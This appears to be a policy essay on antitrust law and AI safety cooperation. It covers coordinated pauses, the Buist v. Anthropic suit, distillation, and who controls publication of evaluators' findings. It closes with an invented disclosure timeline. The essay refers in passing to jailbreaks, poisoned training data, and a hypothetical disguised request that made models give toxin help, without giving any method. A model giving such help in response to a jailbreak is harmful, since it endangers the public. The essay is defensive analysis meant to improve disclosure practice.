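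The companies could reduce this risk by promising the auditor to pause a model only if that model failed. The auditor could still publish its findings, and the other developers could decide for themselves what to do. This would stop work on the model known to be dangerous, but a rival could still develop a similar one that nobody had tested. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face the same choice if it told members when to delay a model.

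The fourth version is a law that requires developers to pause. It is safe under antitrust law, because a company that obeys a legal order isn't conspiring with anyone. It also solves the prisoner's dilemma, since the government can punish a company that doesn't pause. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution but sees no sign that Congress is about to pass one.

Better drafting alone cannot remove the legal risk of a private agreement to pause. An effective pause needs a clear commitment, notice of failures, checks on compliance and a penalty for breaking the deal. Each of these also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what it required. A vaguer agreement is easier to defend but gives each company less reason to trust the others.

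OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assistance presumably requires the other company's consent, so Felstead thinks keeping the promise might involve an illegal agreement. It is hard to say when this problem would arise, because the charter doesn't define a safety-conscious project and gives only a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

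### Existing protection for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives ordinary joint research its best legal protection. It requires courts to judge contractual research ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC of their venture can also limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. If ten million subscribers each overpaid $2 a month for six months, they would lose $120 million. An ordinary antitrust judgment would triple that to $360 million, while companies in a notified venture would owe $120 million.

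The act covers experiments, tests and exchanges of research information, which describes most joint safety work. It excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a member's products, so it wouldn't protect a pause. It also excludes exchanges about prices, costs and sales that the project doesn't reasonably need. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

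Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the act is rarely useful in AI because research moves too fast for formal contracts. That objection is fair when an engineer finds a flaw and wants to warn a competitor the same day, but it is less convincing for planned projects. OpenAI and Anthropic's lawyers were discussing a binding agreement to test each other's models in 2026, so paperwork alone would not have kept the companies from using the act.

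Courts also apply the rule of reason to standards bodies' standards work, but the planned authority would qualify only if it adopted the kind of open and balanced procedures described earlier. Even then, the protection would cover the authority but not the companies taking part in it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts some exchanges from antitrust law. Companies may share signs of a cyber threat, defenses against it and help in dealing with it. One developer could therefore warn another about hackers attacking its servers. The exemption wouldn't cover a warning that a new model can help design a biological virus or has learned to hide its intentions. The act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress then revived it through short extensions, so a company has to check that it's still in force before relying on it.

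A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it won't say whether it would. A favourable reply describes only the department's present intention and doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. The process often takes months, and a company could end up worse off than before it asked if the department won't state its position. When Felstead surveyed these options in November 2025, no frontier developer appeared to have requested a letter.

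Until December 2024, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC had issued in 2000. The guidelines included "safety zones" for partners who together held no more than 20% of a market, and for research where at least three other independent efforts could serve as substitutes. These zones would have done little for the leading AI companies. They are too large for the first, and a venture including most of them would leave too few independent efforts to meet the second. But the guidelines also explained when the agencies would apply the rule of reason.

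The agencies withdrew their earlier guidelines without replacing them. When the agencies' new leadership asked for comments on what should follow, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained about the lack of a replacement and asked for specific guidance on AI safety. The Mercatus Center, another market-oriented research group, asked for guidance on safety testing and standards. The ICLE, which studies law and economics, proposed a 25% safety zone for research and lenient treatment of safety standards that are open to everyone. The agencies were still working on new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and antitrust experts were still asking for AI guidance in November.

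It is unclear how much safety work the legal uncertainty has prevented. Just Security calls antitrust fears a central obstacle, citing years of public requests from the companies and private remarks by their employees. But companies have reasons to blame the law, since it sounds better than admitting they don't want to help a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption. The fear is probably real for conversations about timing and quick, informal contact between engineers, and partly an excuse elsewhere.

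### The request for a waiver

Anthropic said in an essay in the first half of 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate a slower pace. He wanted the government to mediate talks "or at least enable" them by granting "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports.

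OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin work. His position conflicts with Amodei's less than it seems to. Companies can probably test models and write standards under existing law, as Altman implied, but Amodei had good reason to ask first about an agreement on pace.

Even a waiver from the administration might not have been enough. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but they can't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Blocking those suits normally takes an act of Congress. One possible exception is Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it as a subject for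 further study. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Some members of Congress were already trying to change the law. On 23 July, two senators and two representatives, two from each party, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information, help each other or agree on delays to deal with certain dangers, including help with weapons of mass destruction, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and theft of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill.

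The July bill would make the second version of coordinated pausing legal under strict conditions. The companies would have to tell the Justice Department before agreeing on a delay. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce one of the dangers listed in the bill. The department could still ask a court to stop them. The Just Security article says abuse is highly unlikely with these safeguards, but the people who wrote it had worked on an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill.

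### Buist v. Anthropic

The customers filed their suit, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in a federal court in northern California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the four developers agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

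*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and uses no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs allege that Amodei's essay was the offer, that supportive replies posted the same day by Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis were the acceptance, and that OpenAI's disclosure on 15 September of its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind was the confirmation.

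The plaintiffs also point to a July statement signed by senior employees of several developers, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, notes that the statement asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement is poor evidence of a private deal, because American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for regulation. The plaintiffs themselves say they don't object to companies asking for rules or an exemption, or to any company slowing down on its own.

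The main weakness of the case is that nobody has identified what the companies agreed to do. Supporting a slower pace in general is different from promising to delay a particular model, and the public statements set no dates, limits or penalties. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models four days after the suit. The work OpenAI disclosed may have concerned tests or standards. Even if the court applied the per se rule, the subscribers would have to show that the agreement had harmed them by delaying better products.

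Unlike most people who allege a conspiracy, the plaintiffs don't have to infer contact between the companies from similar behaviour, because the executives answered each other in public. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs will probably be able to demand internal messages, which could show whether the companies discussed anything more definite. The case is known so far only from the complaint, and there is no reported ruling on whether it can go ahead.

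The complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent. If courts accepted that reasoning, a developer that asked the government whether a safety project was legal would create evidence against itself. Companies would then have even less reason to request business review letters.

The White House has also encouraged the companies to cooperate, first by telling three of them to agree on standards and then through the accord of 29 September. That encouragement wouldn't necessarily protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known about their scheme or tacitly approved it. The accord is a less obvious target than Amodei's proposal, though, because it contains no promise to delay models.

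### Opposition to an exemption

Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded to the proposal by saying everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying the companies wanted barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers.

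His concern about the combination is reasonable. Regulation can keep new companies out, and an exemption can let the existing ones stop competing, which leaves dissatisfied customers with no alternative. But the argument is much stronger against a broad exemption than against permission to discuss specific dangers under government supervision. Amodei described his request as narrow. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the companies' approaches to Congress and regulators in October as a bid for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. A published draft of the exemption they wanted would help settle which description is right.

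President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation and said efforts to limit AI were part of a "conspiracy". Law360 reported that a senior US official was more cautious, saying in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The administration thus wanted rival companies to write standards and police each other, but showed little interest in telling them how far they could legally go.

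In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether rivals who slow or coordinate the release of new AI need special protection. According to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One expert said industries had long used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition. Another thought a standards organisation could deal with safety under existing law, and a third preferred direct regulation of AI because the developers had shown that their incentives weren't enough.

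The experts disagreed about whether safety can count as a benefit under the rule of reason. Some thought ordinary analysis could handle legitimate cooperation. One objected that agencies and courts should not weigh competition against other social goals, and that the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid it. On that view, participants in a safety project would have to show that it helps competition, for example by producing better products, not just that it prevents disasters. Joint testing can often meet that standard, but a pause usually can't.

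Guidance would therefore help most with the work that is already least risky. With it, a company's lawyers could let engineers exchange test methods or report a dangerous flaw without months of review. It wouldn't stop a suit like *Buist*, because the agencies' views don't bind customers. If Congress wants companies to be able to pause together, it will have to exempt their agreement from antitrust law or require the pause by statute. A requirement is better for safety because it also binds companies that would refuse to sign an agreement.

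### When competitors cooperate against copying

News reports in April 2026 described an exchange among Frontier Model Forum members about rivals copying their models. In this technique, called distillation, a developer sends many questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that Chinese developers were doing this on an industrial scale, often by disguising who they were. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3.

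Stopping this copying has a safety purpose. A copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without reliably acquiring the original's safeguards. If the copier publishes the weights, the copy is as hard to safeguard and monitor as any other open-weight model. AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed ones in cyberattack skills in 2025, but only four to seven months behind by mid-2026. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that distillation had helped shrink America's overall lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Neither comparison separates the effect of copying from that of the followers' own research.

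Each company also has trouble stopping a campaign to copy its model alone. Suppose three companies sell models of similar ability, and each has an 80% chance of blocking such a campaign. If their chances are independent, a copier who tries all three will succeed against at least one 49% of the time. Sharing suspicious account details, network addresses and patterns of questions could help all three recognise the same campaign.

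But the companies would want to stop copying even if it were harmless. A distilled model is a cheap competitor, and Kimi K3's users don't pay Anthropic. The exchange therefore serves both safety and the companies' market position, so the details of what they share and do are more useful for judging it than their motives.

Companies can fairly easily defend sharing technical signs of fraud, since each can then decide for itself which accounts to close. Agreeing to refuse a particular customer would be much riskier, because it could amount to a group boycott. Agreeing to limit new models to trusted customers for the first few months would also be much riskier, because it would restrict what the companies sell. It might delay copying, but only if every company with a comparable model took part.

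According to Just Security, Meserole said the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. This suggests the exchange described in April was limited to detection. Also in April, the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, but that promise doesn't change the law.

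Looking at whom the exchange includes and whom it targets could help outsiders tell whether it mainly serves safety or protects sales. A safety programme would offer its warnings to SpaceXAI and small developers outside the Forum, whose models may also be worth copying, and would concentrate on models with dangerous abilities. A programme designed mainly to protect sales would keep the information among the six members and pursue an American start-up that copied a harmless writing assistant as hard as a Chinese laboratory that copied a model good at hacking.

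The July bill draws part of this line by covering distillation only when one of the four named countries is behind it and it poses a significant threat to national security. It also requires companies to prove that they acted exclusively to reduce the danger. That may be difficult in distillation cases, one of the main problems the bill is supposed to solve, because a company that stops a copier also protects its own revenue. Congress could instead protect exchanges that a company can show were necessary for security, even if they also helped its business, and leave agreements about customers and release dates under stricter rules.

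## Who decides what is published, and when

Much of what companies, institutes and outside testers learn about AI models is never published. Some of it should stay private, such as a jailbreak that nobody has fixed yet. But the company whose model is being tested often decides how much to withhold for such reasons, and readers of the finished report can rarely judge what is missing. How independent a finding is therefore depends on the company's rights over the draft. Letting the company read the draft and point out mistakes does little harm, but if it can block the draft, it controls the result even when someone else did the testing.

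### Five powers over a draft

Companies and testers tend to use the word "review" for five different powers: seeing a draft, correcting its facts, redacting secrets, delaying publication and forbidding it.

A company that can read the testers' draft but not change it can prepare a response, or fix a flaw before attackers read about it. It might also publish a more flattering account first.

A report usually improves when the company whose model was tested can correct factual errors. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader wrongly marked Claude down for refusing politely, a mistake Anthropic's staff would have been well placed to spot. The risk is that a company treats a judgement as a factual error. Company records may contradict a factual claim such as "The attack worked in 12 of 50 attempts", but "The safeguard is weak" is the testers' opinion. Testers can protect themselves by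 deciding which corrections to accept and printing the company's objections next to the report.

Redaction is more dangerous because it can remove the evidence for a conclusion. A company allowed to cut anything it considers confidential could take out the worrying results and leave the reassuring ones. The harm is smaller if the contract lists in advance what the company can cut, someone else settles disputes, and the testers are allowed to tell readers that something important is missing.

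A short delay in publication can be useful, for instance while engineers repair a flaw. But companies replace models every few months, so a long delay can make a finding worthless, and an indefinite delay amounts to a ban on publication.

A company's power to forbid publication makes even the reports it allows less credible, because readers who know it could have blocked a bad result learn very little from a good one. The main threats to independence are therefore a veto, an unlimited delay and a one-sided right to redact.

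Companies can also control which findings are published without editing a draft. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026, which left AISI with no pre-release results to publish. A company can also publish outside testers' results itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reports these results "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents a developer publishes about new models. OpenAI therefore chooses which findings to include and how to word them.

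### What the agreements allow

The table compares five arrangements covered in earlier sections or announced in late 2026. "Unclear" means that the public descriptions leave room for doubt.

| Arrangement | Who publishes | What can be cut, and who decides | Delay | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, 2025 | Each company, in its own report, on the same day | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
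| AISI's tests | AISI, which publishes a selection of results | Proprietary, sensitive and national security information; unclear who settles disputes | Unclear | Unclear |
| CAISI's agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| METR's staff at Anthropic, October 2026 | METR | Sensitive information in categories set in advance; Anthropic decides what falls in them | Unclear | None |
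| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, November 2026 | Each assessor | Confidential information; OpenAI can redact it | OpenAI may request one; unclear whether a request is binding | Assessors publish independently |

The AISI entry is based on the policy the institute set out in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The OpenAI entry is based on the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors, each with an agreed scope.

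CAISI is the most troubling case. It is a US government body and taxpayers fund its tests, yet it appears to have less clear rights to publish than the private evaluators, which have no official authority.

Everyone who signs a joint paper normally has to accept the final text, so any partner can delay publication by refusing. Companies that write separate reports, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, don't need each other's agreement on every sentence unless they have promised otherwise. Separate reports also let readers compare the two accounts.

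### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months and sees much of what its employees see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants outsiders to examine the material and report their evidence and conclusions.

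Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and about the same access as the company's own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It also works with other evaluators, who get less access and more limited rights to publish.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly accurate. Examiners work for a public authority that has a legal right to be in the bank and can order it to change, and METR has neither that right nor that power. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has and because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. However, METR can make its findings public, while bank examiners keep most of theirs confidential.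 Because publicity is METR's only real power, it has more to lose from redactions than a bank examiner would.

METR's first large assessment from inside Anthropic showed how much those redactions can remove. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October 2026, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

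METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the company down.

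In this case, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the fixed categories it announced in October. METR had started work two months before that announcement, so older terms may have applied. A later report under the October terms would show whether the categories make a difference.

Other controls applied before METR had written anything. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capability research. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

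The assessment still gave the public information that Anthropic had not. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The confidential version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but people who read only that sentence would have thought Anthropic was further from a twofold speedup than its own staff did.

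METR also disagreed with Anthropic in print. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Prior review evidently didn't stop METR from publishing this unwelcome conclusion, but it did prevent readers from checking the evidence behind the main estimate.

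Redactions don't always matter this much. In early 2026, METR studied the risks of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It gave each company a private report, then published a common one after the companies had approved any non-public information in it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR can also judge the cuts a company makes to its own report. It did so in March in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), after Anthropic had shown it the unredacted text. An outsider who has read both versions can tell the public whether the missing parts would change a report's conclusions, though the public has to trust that outsider.

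A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full text of the November assessment, and the company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), then replied under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

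The committee's request is reasonable because it doesn't build AI models and could read the evidence without using it to compete. Anthropic could still worry about leaks or about setting a precedent for every other parliament. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts heavy redactions if they are necessary to get the assessment at all, but thinks the US Congress should demand the complete version. Congress could issue a subpoena, which would be harder for an American company to refuse than a letter from a committee in London.

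### Good reasons to withhold, and how to abuse them

Companies and governments mainly give four reasons for keeping a finding private. Each reason is sometimes valid, but can also be used as an excuse to withhold a finding that is merely embarrassing.

A report shouldn't include instructions for making a nerve agent, even as proof that a model supplied them. But testers can usually publish how often the model helped, how much expertise the user needed and whether the safeguards detected the requests. A company abuses this reason for withholding information if it calls the success rate itself dangerous. A fair test is whether a particular sentence would let readers do harm they couldn't have done before.

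Publishing an attack that still works puts users at risk, which is a reason to wait until the company repairs the flaw. But this gives a company that wants to delay publication an incentive to repair the flaw slowly. Setting a fixed publication date removes most of that incentive.

**Trade secrets.** Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is both commercial and safety-related, because rivals who learned Anthropic's methods could speed up, and in Gan's model of the AI race a faster race is more dangerous. But companies could use the same argument to withhold almost any evidence of how quickly they are advancing, which is what the public most needs to know. Byrne took Anthropic's explanation as further evidence that companies put competition ahead of public safety.

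Publishing the results of classified tests can harm national security by revealing which attacks a government fears or which of its own systems are vulnerable. Officials decide whether to release these results, and they may also want to protect a favoured company or avoid criticism of a policy. Nobody has publicly explained the reported order to CAISI to stop publishing. An agency could keep its results classified and still disclose how many models it tested, when it tested them and which legislators have seen the findings.

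Trade secrets and national security are reasons to limit who sees a finding, but not to keep it from everyone outside the developer. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises METR's proposal for several levels of disclosure for information about risks. A developer could share information it won't publish with government bodies, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary.

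Outside researchers can handle developers' confidential information carefully. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), for example, describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name.

METR also acknowledges that wider disclosure may discourage developers from looking for risks. If a company has to publish every worrying result, its easiest option is to run fewer tests. Disclosure rules therefore work best when developers must run certain tests or an outsider chooses the tests.

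### Private sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also warn each other without telling the public. All the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to do so in March 2025. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the arrangement is voluntary, restricted to members and covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities and flaws**, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
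- **Threats**, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate frontier models, including who may be behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as help with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks, or the ability to act autonomously.

Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Developers can therefore publish a finding and also warn other companies privately.

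In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* adds that members used the material to make their models safer, and that the Forum used it to develop guidance and test data on risky cyber and biology questions. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

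The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes the Forum's information-sharing channel from incident reporting and incident response. Suppose an engineer at one company discovers a new jailbreak and tells colleagues at five others. This is information sharing, which is usually voluntary, continuous and meant to prevent harm. If a criminal then uses the jailbreak to break into a hospital's network, the company may have to notify a public authority. Such incident reporting is triggered by a specific event and usually goes only from company to authority. Incident response includes closing the criminal's account, repairing the safeguard and helping the hospital recover.

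The Forum warns against combining the three. If companies had to report to a regulator everything they told each other, they would tell each other less. It also wants deadlines that leave time for proper analysis, because a company that must explain an incident within hours may guess. Both points are sensible, but they also suit the Forum's members, who would face fewer duties and longer deadlines. A rule could protect voluntary warnings while requiring quick notice of serious incidents and a later explanation.

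Members may use what they learn only for safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing tests or preparing for incidents. This restriction should make companies more willing to share, since a rival isn't supposed to use a warning to build a better product. It is hard to enforce, though, because an engineer who learns how a competitor's safeguard works can't forget it when designing the next model.

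A warning shared privately can go out the same day, without months of writing and legal checks, and fewer attackers will see it. Companies may also show rivals research they wouldn't publish, because a private exchange is less likely to produce bad headlines.

But outsiders can't tell how well the channel works. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" without saying how many warnings members sent, how serious they were or how long repairs took. It could publish those numbers without helping attackers. Suppose members exchanged 80 warnings in one year and repaired half the flaws within ten days. Readers could compare those figures with the next year's, and a fall to five warnings would raise questions.

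*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a broader case for publication. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can along with their conclusions. Companies could then copy each other's precautions and find out whether they work. Scientists outside the industry, who don't profit from faster development, could join the discussion. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

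Cotra doubts that private exchange could replace publication, even among the companies. Giving a competitor detailed information is socially and legally difficult, and Cotra writes that people have tried to share evidence privately between companies and found it very hard. Researchers at AI companies therefore learn about each other's work mainly from public papers and reports, which often leave out the practical details they need.

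The Forum's account is more positive, but the two accounts mostly concern different things. A jailbreak is short, urgent and easy to describe, so a private channel suits it. A company's methods for training its models to behave, or for monitoring them for deception, take much longer to explain and check. Outside criticism of these methods is more useful, and there is usually less reason to keep them secret, except where the details would also help rivals build more capable models. Cotra, who didn't publish every prompt from METR's own investigation of a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, accepts that evaluators have to redact some intellectual property.

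### The deadline in computer security

After decades of argument about secrecy, most computer security researchers now accept coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later, on a timetable both know. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has set the best-known deadline, which is 90 days. If the maker repairs the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so users can install the repair. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, has traditionally allowed 45 days.

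The deadline doesn't depend on the maker's consent. A company can ask for more time, and Project Zero may add up to 14 days if a repair is nearly ready, but the company can't postpone publication forever by doing nothing. OpenAI's right to request delays from its embedded assessors would be close to this practice if assessors could refuse or if every delay had a limit, but without either it would be much closer to a veto.

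Any deadline is a compromise, because somebody else may find the flaw during the wait. If there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker discovers it, and nobody repairs it, the chance that an attacker has it after 45 days is

1 − 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 36%

After 90 days it is about 60%. Waiting is worthwhile only if the maker uses the time to repair the flaw.

AI models fit this system imperfectly. A software maker can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code, but retraining a model may not fully remove the weakness that a jailbreak exploits. A dangerous capability isn't a bug, and the company may have built it deliberately. For such findings, the deadline should give the company time to strengthen safeguards or restrict access, and the report should appear even if the capability remains.

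### Registration and publication rights in medicine

In medicine, drug companies could run many trials and publish the ones they liked. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration with the articles in medical journals. The agency considered 38 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in print. Of the other 36, only three appeared as clearly unfavourable, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and 22 never appeared. In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared to have succeeded, while the agency considered 51% of all the trials positive.

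Registration makes such gaps visible, but someone still has to insist that they be filled. Since 2005, leading journals have refused to publish trials whose organisers had not registered them publicly before enrolling the first patient. Each entry includes what the researchers plan to measure, so they can't easily hide a trial or switch to a more flattering measure later. American law also requires many trials to report their results within a year of collecting the main data. But when Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked in 2020, organisers had met that deadline in only about 41% of due trials.

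Researchers also need a contractual right to publish. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, found that cheaper versions of the thyroid drug Synthroid worked as well as Synthroid itself. Synthroid's maker had paid for the study under a contract that required the company's written consent to publish. Dong withdrew the article in January 1995, shortly before a journal was due to print it, and it appeared only in 1997. Many universities now refuse contracts with such a veto and give the sponsor a month or two to comment, with a limited extension if it needs to apply for a patent.

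AI evaluators could easily adopt both practices. Before testing begins, an institute could register the model's code name, the dangers it will look for, the main tests and a date for the report. Anthropic's decision to drop METR's check of its computing power would then have left public evidence even if METR had not mentioned it. The institute could deposit the exact questions with a third party and release them once they are no longer useful.

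Registration would suit open-ended investigations less well. METR's researchers didn't know in advance which internal data would be most informative, and a strict plan could have stopped them from following a lead. They could still register the question and the publication date, and note any later changes.

### A flaw in three companies' models

An invented case shows how these rules could work together. Two rival developers, Alder and Birch, run a joint study with a government institute. They find that a disguised request makes both companies' models give detailed help with producing a toxin. The institute then tries the request on the public product of a third company, Cedar, and it works there too. Cedar is not part of the study or a member of the Frontier Model Forum.

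If Alder and Birch used only the Forum's channel, the other members would learn of the flaw quickly, but Cedar would learn of it only if somebody decided to tell it, and the public might never hear about it. Suppose instead that the partners agreed on the following timetable before they began.

| Day | What happens | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researchers send the full attack to Alder's and Birch's security teams | Nobody can stop the warning |
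| 1 | The institute reproduces the attack on Cedar's product and sends Cedar the details | Alder and Birch may remove their own trade secrets but can't hold back the warning |
| 2 | Alder warns the other Forum members | Birch may correct the description of its own model |
| 7 | The institute announces that it has reported a flaw affecting several developers and will publish on day 90. It gives no names and no method | A company may object only that the wording would help attackers |
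| 45 | The institute tests all three models again and tells each company its own result | Each company may dispute its result and ask for a repeat |
| 60 | All three companies receive the draft and have 14 days to correct facts and propose cuts | Alder, Birch and Cedar, on equal terms |
| 74–84 | An independent reviewer with no stake in the companies settles disputed cuts | No further appeal |
| 90 | The institute publishes the report | Nobody can forbid it |
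| 120 | The institute publishes the technical method, if all three companies have repaired the flaw | A company may show that publication would still be dangerous |

The report on day 90 names the three companies and gives the attack's success rate on each model before and after repairs. It includes the date of each repair and the companies' replies. It leaves out the disguised request and the models' answers about the toxin, and explains why.

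The institute contacts Cedar because a warning from two competitors could look like an attempt to disrupt its business. Cedar never promised to keep the attack private, so it could publish it at once, though it has little reason to because that would expose its own users. Even so, the institute should send Cedar only what it needs to make a repair, and nothing about Alder's or Birch's internal systems.

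Alder finishes its repair on day 20 and wants to announce it. A detailed announcement would reveal the weakness in its rivals' models, so the partners' contract lets Alder state only that it has fixed a security problem. The two companies agree to keep quiet about the flaw, but not on when they will release new models. Their agreement should therefore be much easier to defend under competition law than an agreement to pause.

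On day 80, Cedar asks for another 60 days. The institute gives it 14 days if Cedar can name a date for the repair, as Project Zero might. After that, the report appears with Cedar's objection attached. Withholding the whole report until Cedar was ready would let the least careful company control what everyone else may know.

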